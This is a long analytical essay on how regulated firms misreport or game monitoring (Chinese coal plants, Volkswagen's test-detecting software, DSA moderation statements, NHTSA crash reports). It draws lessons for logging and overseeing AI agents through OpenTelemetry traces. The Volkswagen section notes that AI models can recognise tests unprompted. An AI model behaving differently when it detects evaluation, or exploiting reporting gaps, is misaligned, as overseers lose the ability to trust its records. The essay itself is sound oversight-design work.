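City air monitors measure pollution from every source. Valerie Karplus, Shuang Zhang and Douglas Almond (2018) studied monitors inside the smokestacks of Chinese coal plants, a setup closer to the American system. Tougher SO2 limits took effect for many existing plants in July 2014. The researchers compared the SO2 concentrations that plants reported before and after then with NASA satellite measurements of the air above them.

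Reported concentrations fell by about 14% on average. Satellite data broadly supported the plants' figures where the new limits were relatively lenient, but did not show a matching fall in the regions with the strictest limits. Plants in those regions had to make the most difficult cuts, so they had the most to gain from reporting false data.

This comparison works well for testing a whole group of plants, but it is weak evidence against any single plant. The satellite passes over only about once a day and also picks up SO2 from nearby factories, and wind and cloud add more noise. The satellite data is valuable mainly because a plant manager cannot alter it. For AI agents, the records of a bank or online shop outside the operator's control could provide a similar check.

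### Cleaner air on test days

In the United States, many monitors of outdoor particle pollution long ran only one day in six to save money. The EPA publishes the schedule in advance, so anyone can look up which days the monitors will run. Eric Zou (2021) used satellite data from 2001 to 2013 to compare the air around these monitors on days when they were on with days when they were off.

Particle pollution was about 1.6% lower on days when the monitors were on. The monitors ran on a six-day cycle, which neither the weather nor the working week follows, so the gap is hard to explain unless people were responding to the schedule. The gap was larger when an area was at greater risk of breaking federal limits. Local governments were also more likely to issue air-quality warnings on monitored days, which suggests that some officials helped to lower pollution on those days.

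The average effect is small, and nobody needed to falsify anything. Each reading was accurate for its day, but the sample did not represent the other five days. Banks that shrink their balance sheets just before the end of a quarter create a similar problem. A regulator could remove most of it by measuring every day, or by picking days at random and keeping them secret. For AI agents, storing every record and choosing afterwards which ones to examine would have the same effect.

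### Auditors, monitors and a market in India

The Chinese and American studies detect misreporting and avoidance but don't show how to fix them. Researchers working with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat ran experiments to find out.

Gujarat required its more polluting factories to hire private auditors, who measured the factories' emissions and reported to the regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013) worked with 473 factories and changed the rules for a randomly chosen half. In that group, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. A second team repeated some of the measurements, and in the second year auditors earned more if their figures were accurate.

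Under the old rules, auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was above it. Under the new ones, they were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. The factories then cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations, a modest improvement. This shows that honest reporting can lead factories to pollute less if the regulator might act on the reports. But the experiment changed how auditors were assigned, paid and supervised all at once, so it cannot show which change mattered most.

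Replacing the auditor with a machine was less effective on its own. In Surat, Greenstone, Pande, Ryan and Anant Sudarshan had factories install CEMS in random order. The monitors sent live particle readings to the regulator, but the regulator did not change how it punished polluters, and the factories that got monitors first showed no clear drop in emissions.

In 2019 the same regulator opened a market in particle pollution, using these monitors. In an experiment with about 300 large factories in Surat, a random half had to hold a permit for every kilogram they emitted, and the regulator could deduct money from a deposit if they fell short. The other half had the same monitors but stayed under the old rules. The factories in the market emitted 20% to 30% less than the others, and almost all of them obtained the permits they needed. The monitors alone cannot explain the difference, since both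 groups had them but only the market put a price on each recorded kilogram.

Surat's market copied the central feature of the Acid Rain Program with a regulator that had far fewer resources, so the American results are less likely to have depended on an unusually capable agency. Surat's market also had the advantage that a kilogram of dust is much easier to define than an unauthorized action by an AI agent.

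### Volkswagen's test mode

A company can also pass a test that uses accurate instruments and independent testers if its product detects when it is being tested. Regulators used to measure car emissions mainly in laboratories. In these tests, the car runs on rollers through a fixed pattern of speeds for about half an hour, and nobody turns the steering wheel because the car stays in place. Instruments analyse the exhaust during the run.

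Volkswagen wrote software for its diesel cars that detected these conditions. According to the EPA's notice of violation in September 2015, the software used the position of the steering wheel, the speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. If these matched an official test, the car ran its pollution controls fully. On the road it ran them less, and emissions of nitrogen oxides rose to as much as 40 times the legal limit. The company had sold nearly half a million of these cars in the US and later said that about 11 million worldwide had the software.

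No calibration check would have caught this, because the laboratory's readings were correct. The first strong evidence came from researchers at West Virginia University, who in 2013 put portable instruments in three diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides and another emitted 5 to 20 times the limit, while the third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within it. The International Council on Clean Transportation, which paid for the study, had expected to find that American diesels were clean.

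Volkswagen spent more than a year offering technical explanations and recalled cars for a software update that fixed little. It admitted the deception only after the EPA and California's regulator refused to approve its 2016 diesel models. Since September 2017 the European Union has required road tests as well as laboratory tests for new types of car. Traffic, hills and weather vary from trip to trip, so software has no fixed pattern to recognise. The AI models that recognise tests can do so without anyone programming them to.

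## Online platforms' reports on automated moderation decisions

Unlike a smokestack monitor's readings, records from AI agents would mostly describe decisions. Online platforms already report decisions in standard fields on a huge scale. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires a platform that removes or restricts a user's content to give the user a statement of reasons. The platform must also send the statement, without personal data, to the European Commission, the EU's executive, which publishes it in the DSA Transparency Database.

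The largest platforms began reporting to the DSA transparency database in September 2023, and other platforms had to report from February 2024. Four months later, only one of those other platforms had started, according to Nordot's *Companies see backlog in DSA transparency database*. By about September 2026, the European Commission counted 367 active platforms. They had submitted 3.8 billion statements on moderation decisions in 180 days. That is about 21 million a day, so the database receives as many records in a little over two hours as drug companies send the FDA in a year. The platforms marked 43% of the decisions as fully automated.

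Much of this volume concerns product listings rather than political speech. *Automated Transparency* (Kaushal, van de Kerkhof and colleagues, 2024) examined 131 million statements from ten days in November 2023. Google Shopping sent 52% of them, often because a seller had put promotional text over a product photo.

### One record

Suppose a marketplace's software takes down a listing for a child's car seat that has no safety approval. The table uses the fields from the European Commission's *API and Schema*, except for a few minor ones.

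| Field | Entry | Required? |
|---|---|---|
| Restriction | Removal of content | Yes |
| Ground | Breaks the platform's terms | Yes |
| Clause | Section 4.2, product safety | Yes |
| Explanation | The seat has no approval label | Yes |
| Facts relied on | Software found no label in the photos | Yes |
| Also illegal? | Yes | No |
| Category | Unsafe, non-compliant or prohibited products | Yes |
| Keyword | Unsafe or non-compliant products | No |
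| Type of content | Product | Yes |
| Countries | All 27 EU members | Yes |
| Date posted | 1 September 2026 | Yes |
| Date restricted | 3 September 2026 | Yes |
| What prompted the decision | Platform's own initiative | Yes |
| Automated detection | Yes | Yes |
| Automated decision | Fully | Yes |

The ground for a decision can be the law or the platform's terms. The restriction can affect the content's visibility, payments to the user, access to the service or the user's account. Reports have separate fields for detection and decision because software often finds a suspicious item that a person then judges.

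Platforms can send up to 100 statements at a time through a software interface. The database rejects the whole batch if any statement lacks a required field or contains an entry that isn't allowed, such as "maybe" for whether a decision was automated.

These checks ensure that a field is filled in, but not that the entry is useful. In *Record Sufficiency*, Brandes (2026) examined 25 statements from 25 platforms. One had the word "VIDE", French for "empty", in the required field for facts. In 18 of the 25, no free text explained why the item broke the rule. A language model coded the statements and Brandes checked the coding, so the exact count is somewhat uncertain.

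The much larger sample that Kaushal and colleagues studied had the same problem. Google Shopping put the same paragraph in the facts field of 99.5% of its statements. TikTok used the same sentence in 98.5% of its statements, disclosing only that it had acted on its own initiative. A user or regulator could learn almost nothing about a particular decision from either text.

### Categories that fit everything

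In the same sample, platforms cited their own terms as the ground for 99.8% of decisions and the law for only 0.2%. Platforms' terms usually ban illegal content too, so a decision based on the terms can also involve illegal content. A platform that cites its terms doesn't have to interpret the laws of 27 countries. It can note in the optional field that the content was also illegal, but few platforms do, so anyone who searches the database for illegal content will miss most of it.

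The category should provide more detail, but platforms choose it themselves. *The DSA Transparency Database* (Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci, 2023) analysed all 353 million statements that the eight largest social media platforms sent in the first 100 days. On five of the platforms, the most common category was "scope of platform service", which included nudity, banned goods and language requirements. Keywords could have separated these, but half the platforms used none. About 83% of YouTube's statements had a keyword, but it was always "other". YouTube explained that its "mapping has not yet been completed".

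In July 2025 the Commission renamed this category "other violation of provider's terms and conditions". It also dropped the category for pornography and made adult sexual material an optional keyword under the catch-all. A platform that removes pornography can now choose the catch-all, leave the keyword blank and still follow the format. The catch-all tops the Commission's current list of reported violations.

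*Towards More Granular Reasoning* (Ranucci, Leijten and Graus, 2026) identifies overlapping categories as the underlying flaw. Anything a platform's terms prohibit is a violation of those terms, so a platform that removes a scam can truthfully choose either "scams and fraud" or "other violation", and the format has no rule for deciding between them. The researchers also had a language model match 447 policy documents to the categories, and the catch-all made up 21% of its labels. The model often disagreed with the one person who checked it, so the published categories themselves are better evidence of the overlap than the 21% figure.

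Unlike companies that created unnecessary custom tags in their SEC filings, platforms overuse one catch-all label. The operator of an AI agent could likewise report deleted files, leaked passwords and unauthorized payments as "other policy violation" without making a false entry. A regulator could require the most specific category that applies and reject the catch-all unless the operator explains why nothing else fits.

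### Late and implausible records

The DSA requires platforms to submit statements "without undue delay" but sets no deadline. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) measured the delays in 630 million statements from the same eight platforms for the second half of 2025. LinkedIn and Snapchat generally reported on the day of the decision, and YouTube a day later. TikTok's median delay was 17.6 days, and it submitted nothing on 36 days of the half-year. TikTok had reported on the same day at the launch in 2023, so inexperience with reporting does not explain the delay.

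X, formerly Twitter, had a median delay of 30.9 days. It sent almost nothing for the first eight weeks of the period, then slowly worked through the backlog. Its records are also hard to believe. Nearly all of its roughly 218,000 statements concerned synthetic media, such as AI-generated images, and X recorded almost all of these decisions as made without automation and on the day the content appeared. The 2023 audit had found the same pattern, although X's report at the time described heavy use of automation.

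X's software may copy one date into both fields. Brandes found a statement whose writers admitted doing this because they didn't know when the content had appeared and couldn't upload the record without a date. A required field can produce a false entry when the platform doesn't know the answer, so the format should allow "unknown", and how often platforms use it should be counted.

Even the measured delays depend partly on dates that platforms supply. The database records when a statement arrives, but the platform enters the date of the decision and could make its reporting look prompt by giving a later date.

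### Two sets of figures from one company

Large platforms must also publish transparency reports with totals for their moderation decisions, now every six months. Their formats used to vary, so researchers had to compare the reports with the database by hand. From July 2025 the Commission required common machine-readable templates, and the first reports to use them came out in February 2026. According to the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under DSA bring enhanced clarity*, the categories and keywords now match those in the database, so software can check the reports against it.

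The 2026 audit made this comparison. The table covers decisions that platforms took on their own initiative under their terms between July and December 2025. The two columns should match.

| Platform | In the database (millions) | In its own report (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.9 | 171.8 |
| Instagram | 53.1 | 55.9 |
| Pinterest | 168.6 | 184.3 |
| TikTok | 169.2 | 258.7 |
| LinkedIn | 0.15 | 4.0 |
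| Snapchat | 0.69 | 19.8 |
| YouTube, without ads | 0.17 | 30.0 |
| YouTube ads | 49.0 | 48.3 |
| X | None | 20.9 |

Modest differences could come from how each platform counts decisions, but the gaps for LinkedIn, Snapchat, X and YouTube's ordinary content are far too large for that and suggest that most decisions never reached the database. Snapchat had the opposite problem with decisions that followed a legal notice from a user or organisation. It sent 1.76 million of these to the database but counted only 2,961 in its report.

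Trujillo and colleagues suspect that separate teams prepare the two sets of figures. X scored lowest of the eight for its database records but shared the top score for its report, so the company could evidently produce orderly data. Even if the two sets matched, that would be weaker evidence than a match between reports from the two sides of a derivatives trade, because both sets come from the same company.

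Platforms also disagree about what "fully automated" means. In 2023, Facebook attributed 94% of its content removals to automation in its report, but neither Facebook nor Instagram marked any decision in the database as fully automated. Trujillo and colleagues suggest that Meta, which owns both, may have labelled decisions "partially" automated because its staff later check the software's accuracy. The two platforms still marked none as fully automated in 2025. TikTok, by contrast, recorded 95% of its decisions as automated in the database in 2023 but 45% in its report. The Commission's current figure of 43% could therefore be too high or too low.

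Agent operators will face the same question of which decisions count as automated if a person reviews one run in a thousand. A usable definition would depend on whether a person approved the particular decision before it took effect.

The new templates standardized the layout of the reports more than their content. TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube reported their software's accuracy by country, although the template called for a breakdown by language. YouTube provided a link to a PDF instead of its user numbers. The 2026 audit recommends that software check each report before publication, as US bank regulators have done with the Call Report since 2005. It also recommends that the Commission provide clearer definitions and controlled ways to add information that doesn't fit the template. Several recommendations from 2023 have yet to be carried out. For example, keywords are still optional, and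 the list of content types has no entry for an account.

### What the records leave out

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the database doesn't contain the post, video or listing that the platform restricted. It also omits users' options for appeal because, the FAQ explains, those matter only to the person affected. Leaving out the content protects privacy, but nobody can tell from the record whether the car seat lacked an approval label.

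The database also omits every decision to leave content up. If a platform's software examines a thousand scams and removes ten, the database records only the ten removals. An increase in recorded removals may therefore mean that the platform has become stricter or that it has more scams.

The transparency reports partly fill this gap, because platforms must estimate their software's recall, the share of rule-breaking content it catches. For the second half of 2025, Facebook reported recall of 52%. YouTube reported 0.15% for ordinary user content, alongside an accuracy of 99%. Both of YouTube's figures can be true, because if 1% of videos break the rules, software that approves every video is right 99% of the time and catches nothing. YouTube may also calculate recall in an unusual way. Either explanation is a good reason not to let the operator of an AI agent report accuracy alone.

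Finally, the record has no field for whether the decision was right or whether the platform later reversed it. Platforms reversed nearly 50 million decisions in two years, according to Creatives Unite's *DSA* (2026). Even at the database's early pace of about 1.5 billion statements per 100 days, that is less than 0.5% of the total. Independent dispute bodies overturned platforms' decisions in 52% of the disputes they resolved over one period (eucrim's *Two Years of the Digital Services Act*). Neither figure measures the error rate, because most users never appeal, and those who go to an outside body probably have stronger cases than average.

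A regulator could estimate the error rate by having independent reviewers judge a random sample of decisions again. The reviewers would need the original content, which platforms don't always supply. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) says that in the vast majority of disputes over suspended accounts, platforms are unable or unwilling to provide the content needed for a review.

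### Research and enforcement

Because the data is public, outsiders can check it easily. Researchers found most of the faults described here without asking a platform for anything, and the first audits appeared within months. The Commission offers a dashboard, free analysis software and a search interface for researchers, and runs its own consistency checks.

Researchers have also used the data to study moderation itself. *Trading nuance for scale?* (2025) covers 439 million statements from eight large platforms and finds that platforms made most decisions automatically and applied them uniformly across Europe. The finding about geography is probably more reliable than the one about automation, because platforms use the automation fields loosely.

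The database is less useful for long-term research. Under the Commission's retention policy, the public can download individual records for only 18 months. The Commission then moves them to an internal archive and keeps only totals on the dashboard. By December 2026, the records used in the 2023 audits were no longer available to anyone who had not saved a copy.

*Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (2025) proposes comparing the database and the reports with platforms' internal data. This would be a much stronger test because it could reveal decisions missing from both. The DSA lets approved researchers request internal data from the largest platforms, but Ranucci and colleagues note that this access has been unreliable.

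The role of platforms' statements of reasons in enforcement is harder to trace. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, its first fine under the DSA. Fabbri (2026) explains in *What the EU's X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced* that the case concerned misleading blue checkmarks, a poor archive of advertisements and obstacles to researchers' access. None of these issues depended on statements of reasons. Fabbri adds that the Commission normally keeps its evidence confidential, so officials may use the database of statements to decide whom to investigate without disclosing that they do.

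No public case seems to be based mainly on the database. X submitted almost no reports for eight weeks in 2025, which anyone who downloaded the files could see, and there is no sign that it was penalized.

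## Crash reports and live data from automated vehicles

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, requires companies to report crashes involving automated vehicles, which resemble AI agents in that they act in public with limited human control. NHTSA has opened investigations because of these reports, whereas the European Commission does not seem to have opened any because of its moderation database. The main weakness of the crash data is that some carmakers learn of nearly every crash and others learn of few, so a company may have the most reports only because it is the best informed.

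### Which crashes companies must report

NHTSA's *Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021) first required crash reports from a list of carmakers, software developers and fleet operators. The current version, the *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025 and runs for three years.

The order covers two kinds of system. Driver assistance (Level 2), such as Ford's BlueCruise, can steer and control speed at the same time, but a human must pay attention throughout. Automated driving (Levels 3 to 5) does all the driving in at least some conditions, as in a Waymo robotaxi. A crash counts if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it, so a company can't exclude a crash just because the system handed control back to the driver one second before impact.

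| Most serious result of the crash | Driver assistance | Automated driving |
|---|---|---|
| A death, a trip to hospital, an inflated airbag, or a collision with a pedestrian or cyclist | 5 days | 5 days |
| A tow truck removes a vehicle | No report | 5 days |
| Damage above $1,000 | No report | 15th of the next month |
| Less damage, and the automated car hit something or was the only vehicle involved | No report | 15th of the next month |
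| Less damage, and another vehicle hit the automated car | No report | No report |

The deadline runs from the day the company has notice of the crash. Notice can come from any source, including a lawsuit or a news story. As with drug side effects, the company must report an alleged crash even if it has not verified the facts.

The company fills in a web form whose fields include the vehicle's identification number, the system in use, the road surface, how the car was moving before the crash, what it hit, the worst injury, the source of the company's information, and a written narrative. Companies can ask NHTSA to keep three fields confidential: the software version, whether the car was operating in conditions it was designed for, and the narrative. NHTSA publishes the rest every month, without the day of the crash or the last six digits of the identification number. A company can face penalties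 of up to $27,874 per violation per day for late, incomplete or false reports, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

Until 2025, companies had one day to report the most serious crashes. According to NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*, this forced them to keep staff available on weekends and holidays, while the agency often took several days to follow up. Extending the deadline to five days was sensible, because the extra staffing was justified only if the agency could use the reports that quickly.

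A second change, which is harder to defend, ended the monthly reports in which companies confirmed they had no crashes. This saves paperwork, but NHTSA can no longer tell a company that checked and found no crashes from one that didn't check.

NHTSA expects about 9,600 reports a year from roughly 110 companies, with each report taking two hours. That is about 38 reports per working day, few enough for people to read them all. Online platforms send the EU's moderation database more records in a minute than NHTSA expects in a year.

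### Why better telemetry produces more crashes on paper

Suppose two carmakers each have 100 crashes in which an airbag inflates while driver assistance is on. One maker's cars automatically notify it of such crashes, and it learns of 95. The other maker's cars send nothing, so the company learns of only 20, through complaints and lawsuits. The first maker files almost five times as many reports, although its cars are no more dangerous.

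NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* notes that makers of driver-assistance systems may not hear of a crash unless the owner contacts them, because most of these cars are privately owned. Even then, the owner may not mention that the system was on. Robotaxi companies run their own fleets, and their vehicles have far more sensors, so they miss much less.

The first data release, in June 2022, showed how misleading the counts could be. Tesla accounted for 273 of the 392 driver-assistance crashes and Honda for 90. Tesla had about 830,000 cars with such systems on US roads and Honda about 6 million, so Tesla's reported rate per car was roughly 20 times Honda's. But Tesla's cars transmit data, while Honda relied largely on what customers told it. Tesla drivers may also have used the system for more miles. The true gap could therefore be much smaller, but nobody can calculate it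 from the reports. NHTSA said at the time that telemetry was the most common source of reports overall and that consumer complaints came second for driver assistance.

Even a connected car may not alert its manufacturer to a crash. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB 2026), which investigates serious accidents but cannot write rules, examined two fatal crashes involving Ford's BlueCruise, in San Antonio and Philadelphia. Ford had programs that collected data from its cars to evaluate BlueCruise, but these programs did not transmit direct signs of a crash, such as an inflated airbag (NTSB 2026). Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later from a social media post, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later from the investigators, according to Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems*.

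This discourages carmakers from improving their crash detection, because a company that detects more crashes has to file more reports and may get worse headlines, while one that knows little can stay within the law. Consumer Reports proposes requiring any maker that can receive data from its cars to look for crashes. That would have covered Ford, but it would also give other makers a reason not to connect their cars at all. The NTSB recommends requiring every new car capable of Level 2 driving to notify its maker of reportable crashes, which is better because makers could no longer avoid learning about them. A regulator of AI agents could likewise set a minimum level of logging before it compares operators' incident counts.

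### Crashes without miles

Like drug safety reports, the crash reports can't be used on their own to calculate rates, because companies don't have to tell NHTSA how many vehicles they have or how far those vehicles drive.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by insurers, asked NHTSA to collect monthly mileage by location. NHTSA declined in its *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), describing the order as an early-warning mechanism, not a way to compare companies. It can ask for mileage once it opens an investigation. That argument is fair for choosing which crashes to investigate, since a single strange crash may be reason enough. But without mileage, NHTSA can't tell whether a company's cars are becoming more dangerous.

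Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily, which makes its crash reports much more useful. In 2025 Kristofer Kusano and colleagues, who work for Waymo, compared its cars over 56.7 million driverless miles with human drivers in the same cities. They found that Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries. The researchers have an interest in the result, but outsiders can check it because the crash reports and mileage are public.

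Comparing the crashes also takes a lot of work. IIHS (2026) found many duplicate records, often with conflicting details. After removing the duplicates, it excluded 25% of the remaining records because the event was not on a public road, a human was driving, or there had been no crash. It judged 78% of the rest less severe than the crashes people normally report to the police. That leaves about 165 of every 1,000 deduplicated records for a comparison with human drivers. The institute also wants NHTSA to stop companies from withholding entire narratives, since researchers often need them to work out what happened.

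### From crash reports to a recall

Avride, which tests self-driving cars and carries Uber passengers in Dallas, filed a series of crash reports between December 2025 and April 2026. NHTSA staff watched video of each crash and saw the cars change lanes into other vehicles, fail to slow for stopped traffic and hit objects in the road. The agency opened an investigation on 6 May. NHTSA's *Automated Driving System (ADS) conflict avoidance, driving behavior competence and assertiveness* (2026) lists 16 crashes and one alleged minor injury. A human supervisor was in the driver's seat in every crash. Even without mileage data, 16 crashes in a few months from an estimated fleet of 200 cars was a clear warning.

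In August Avride recalled the software on 223 vehicles. Its filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026), states that updates had already fixed the lane-change fault by 27 April, nine days before the investigation opened. If that is right, the crash reports led to a formal account of the defect, and perhaps to an extra collision warning for the supervisors, after Avride had already made the main repair.

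Avride reached its conclusion by combining the crashes with its records of near misses, events that could have caused serious harm but did not. NHTSA doesn't require companies to report near misses and in May refused to add them, citing the extra work. Near misses can far outnumber crashes, so a regulator that sees only crashes has much less data for finding a pattern. When NHTSA investigated the robotaxi company Cruise, Cruise identified 1,113 reports involving a conflict with a pedestrian, of which only five were collisions (NHTSA).

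Reports of four crashes, one of them fatal, also prompted a much larger investigation of Tesla. In October 2024 NHTSA began examining whether Tesla's driver assistance system, called Full Self-Driving, failed to detect when glare or dust impaired its cameras. The first stage covered an estimated 2.4 million cars.

NHTSA had identified nine incidents by March 2026, when it moved the case to a more detailed stage, according to its *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). Tesla found in its own analysis that a later software update might have affected three of them.

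### Reports that came late or left something out

The same investigation found that, despite its telemetry, Tesla could not consistently identify its own crashes because of limits in how it stored and labelled data. NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting. The fatal crash happened in November 2023, and Tesla reported it in June 2024.

In August 2025 NHTSA opened a separate inquiry into reports that Tesla filed several months or more after the crashes. NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), an October letter to Tesla, asks for a list of every outage since August 2021 that might have affected reporting, including failures in database searches and in the flow of data from cars.

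Cruise's reporting failure was simpler. On 2 October 2023, another car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi hit her, stopped, then moved again and dragged her about 20 feet. According to NHTSA's *Consent Order*, Cruise left the dragging out of the report it filed the next day and out of its ten-day update, and first described it in a report on 3 November.

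No format check would have caught this, because Cruise had filled in the narrative field. But the company had given NHTSA a video of the whole incident before it filed the first report, so the agency could compare the two. In September 2024 Cruise agreed to pay $1.5 million and to report regularly on its software updates, traffic violations and miles driven in each zip code. NHTSA can evidently collect mileage data. Two months later Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report, and agreed to pay another $500,000. California's suspension of its driverless permits in October 2023 probably hurt the company more than either payment.

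### California's disengagement reports

California has long collected the mileage data that NHTSA lacks. Starting in 2014, its Department of Motor Vehicles required companies testing self-driving cars to report each year how far the cars drove themselves and how often they disengaged, or returned control to the human test driver. Journalists ranked the companies by the ratio of miles to disengagements.

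A disengagement counted if the technology failed or if safety required the driver to take over. The second condition depended on what the car would have done next, which each company judged for itself. Google, for example, replayed takeovers in a simulator. Its first report, covering the period to November 2015, included 69 cases in which it judged that safety had required the driver to act, and the simulator predicted a collision in 13 of them. Another company could have used a stricter or looser test.

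Apple's figures show how much the definition of a disengagement mattered. Its report for 2018 listed 69,510 disengagements in 79,745 miles, or about one every 1.1 miles. From July that year, Apple also counted just the "important" ones, which came to 28 in 56,135 miles, or one every 2,005 miles. Better software may explain some of the difference, but the new definition surely explains most of it.

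Companies could also improve their disengagement rate by driving on easy roads. In 2019 the Chinese company Baidu reported one disengagement every 18,050 miles and Waymo reported one every 13,219, but Baidu had driven less than a tenth as far, and few experts concluded that its system was better. Worse, ranking companies by this rate could discourage test drivers from taking over when they should. Counting how often people override an AI agent would create the same problem, since an operator could improve its figures by telling staff to intervene less.

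In April 2025 the department proposed that companies replace disengagement reports with reports of vehicles that get stuck in traffic, failures that prevent the system from driving reliably, and hard braking. Hard braking is a particularly good choice because a sensor can measure it, so the company has less to interpret.

### China's live data from electric cars

China collects data from electric and plug-in hybrid cars whether or not anything goes wrong. Under a 2016 national standard, GB/T 32960, each car sends a record to its maker at least every 30 seconds, and the maker forwards the data to government-backed platforms. The national platform is at the Beijing Institute of Technology.

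The required fields include speed, total mileage, location, battery charge, voltage and current, motor temperature, pedal positions, and the highest and lowest battery temperatures. At 100 kilometres an hour, a car travels more than 800 metres in the 30 seconds between ordinary records, so they can miss a sudden event. If the car raises its most serious alarm, it must therefore send second-by-second records for the 30 seconds before and the 30 seconds after the alarm.

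China's national platform covered about 1.1 million vehicles in 2018 and 6.7 million by the end of 2021. It has probably grown a great deal since, because the country had more than 31 million electric and plug-in vehicles by the end of 2024.

One early use of the platform was to prevent subsidy fraud. In 2016 China's finance ministry named five bus makers that had wrongly claimed about 1 billion yuan, some of it for unfinished vehicles. The government then required many fleet vehicles to drive a minimum distance before their makers could collect the subsidy, and officials could check the distance against the platform's records. A maker that inflated the mileage would also have to invent matching speeds, locations and battery use.

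Officials also look for dangerous batteries. In August 2019 the platform's operators reported finding 79 safety incidents involving 96 vehicles since May, and tracing most of those with a known cause to the battery. Because the platform also receives data from cars that don't catch fire, analysts can compare the two groups and calculate a fire rate. It is less clear whether the platform's warnings have prevented many fires, since there seems to be no independent evaluation.

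Cars lose their signal in underground car parks and sensors freeze on one value, so researchers usually have to clean the records before using them. The data also passes through the maker's server before it reaches the government, so a maker could alter or drop records. The standard covers the battery and motor but not whether driver assistance was on, which is the first thing NHTSA asks. After a Xiaomi car crashed in March 2025 and killed three people, public information about when driver assistance had been on came from Xiaomi, not the platform.

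This data collection seriously intrudes on owners' privacy. The Associated Press reported in 2018 that more than 200 carmakers, including Tesla, Volkswagen and General Motors, were sending location and other data to the platforms, generally without owners' knowledge. An official at the Shanghai platform said that it needed the carmaker's help to identify an owner. That requirement offers weak protection, because a car's movements show where its owner sleeps and works. In 2013 Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues found that four approximate places and times were enough to single out 95% of people in a set of 1.5 million phone users. Chinese rules have classed a car's movements as sensitive personal information since 2021, but the platforms still receive them. Monitoring a battery for fire risk rarely requires the car's exact location, so cars could send their exact location only after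 an alarm.

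## What AI agents record today

The software that runs an AI agent can record every step the agent takes, including the uneventful ones, much as Chinese electric cars do. Companies already keep such records to find faults and control costs. The closest thing to a common format comes from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that defines shared names for the data that programs record about themselves. A regulator could use these records to follow the order of an agent's actions, but by default they omit most of what the regulator would need to judge whether an action was harmful.

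### A trip to Lisbon

Suppose Maya asks a travel company's agent to book a flight to Lisbon and charge it to her saved card, for no more than €250 in total. The agent books a €240 flight. The payment company charges her card, but its reply gets lost. After 30 seconds the agent retries and charges her a second time.

OpenTelemetry calls the record of the whole run a trace and the record of each step a span. Every span has a start time, an end time and an identifier that links it to its trace. Maya's trace might look like this.

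| Span | Start | Length | Other details |
|---|---|---|---|
| `invoke_agent` Trip Booker | 0 s | 51 s | Agent version 3.2, conversation 7781 |
| `chat` | 0 s | 2 s | 1,200 tokens in, 90 out |
| `execute_tool` search_flights | 2 s | 3 s | Call 01 |
| `chat` | 5 s | 3 s | 2,900 tokens in, 110 out |
| `execute_tool` book_flight | 8 s | 4 s | Call 02 |
| `chat` | 12 s | 2 s | 3,300 tokens in, 80 out |
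| `execute_tool` charge_card | 14 s | 30 s | Call 03, error type: timeout |
| `chat` | 44 s | 2 s | 3,500 tokens in, 80 out |
| `execute_tool` charge_card | 46 s | 2 s | Call 04 |
| `chat` | 48 s | 3 s | 3,700 tokens in, 140 out |

The first span covers the whole run. Each `chat` span is a call to the model, and each `execute_tool` span is one use of a tool. Tokens are the fragments of words that models read and write. The input grows because the agent resends the whole conversation with every call to the model.

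Both payments went through, each for €240, but the trace records neither the amounts nor the fact that the first payment succeeded. An engineer who read it would see a failed payment followed by a sensible retry, because the first payment is marked "timeout", which means only that no answer arrived in time.

### What is optional and what is missing

The amounts are missing because the format makes them optional. In the table, the rules for whole runs come from OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, and the rules for single steps come from its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*.

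| Information | Must the trace include it? |
|---|---|
| Type of operation | Yes |
| Type of error | Yes, if the step failed |
| Agent's identifier, name and version | Yes, when available |
| Conversation identifier | Yes, when available |
| Model that the agent requested | Yes, when available |
| Model that actually answered | Recommended |
| Token counts | Recommended |
| Tool's name and call identifier | Recommended |
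| What the agent sent to the tool, and the result | Only if the operator opts in |
| Instructions, user's messages and model's replies | Only if the operator opts in |
| Who authorized the action | No field |
| Whom the action affected | No field |

For a successful tool call, the format strictly requires only the type of operation. A record could therefore follow the format and show only that the agent used some tool at 14:03.

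Leaving out content by default is reasonable because messages are often large and private. OpenTelemetry cites storage costs, legal requirements and the need to limit who can read them. For live systems where volume or privacy is a concern, it recommends storing the content separately and putting a reference to it in the trace. A regulator could then receive the trace without the content and ask for the content only when something looked wrong. The format doesn't yet have a standard way to write the reference.

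The last two rows of the table are a bigger problem, because an operator can't fill them in by changing a setting. OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* lists 50 fields, including one for how random the model's output should be, but none for who approved an action or who bore the consequences. The format serves engineers, who usually want to know why a system is slow, broken or expensive. Operators can add their own fields, but they may use different names for the same information, as companies did with custom tags in their SEC filings.

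*MI9* (Wang, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) is one of several proposals that would fill the gap. It adds events for setting a goal, requesting authorization, starting another agent and asking a human for help, so that software could check rules about the order of events. In one example, a bank transfer triggers an alert if a manager doesn't approve it within 60 seconds. Wang and colleagues tested the system on 1,000 invented scenarios, using traces written by a language model, so it is unclear how well it would work in a real bank. The available detail also depends on the framework used to build the agent, since some frameworks can report plans and goals while others mainly report actions.

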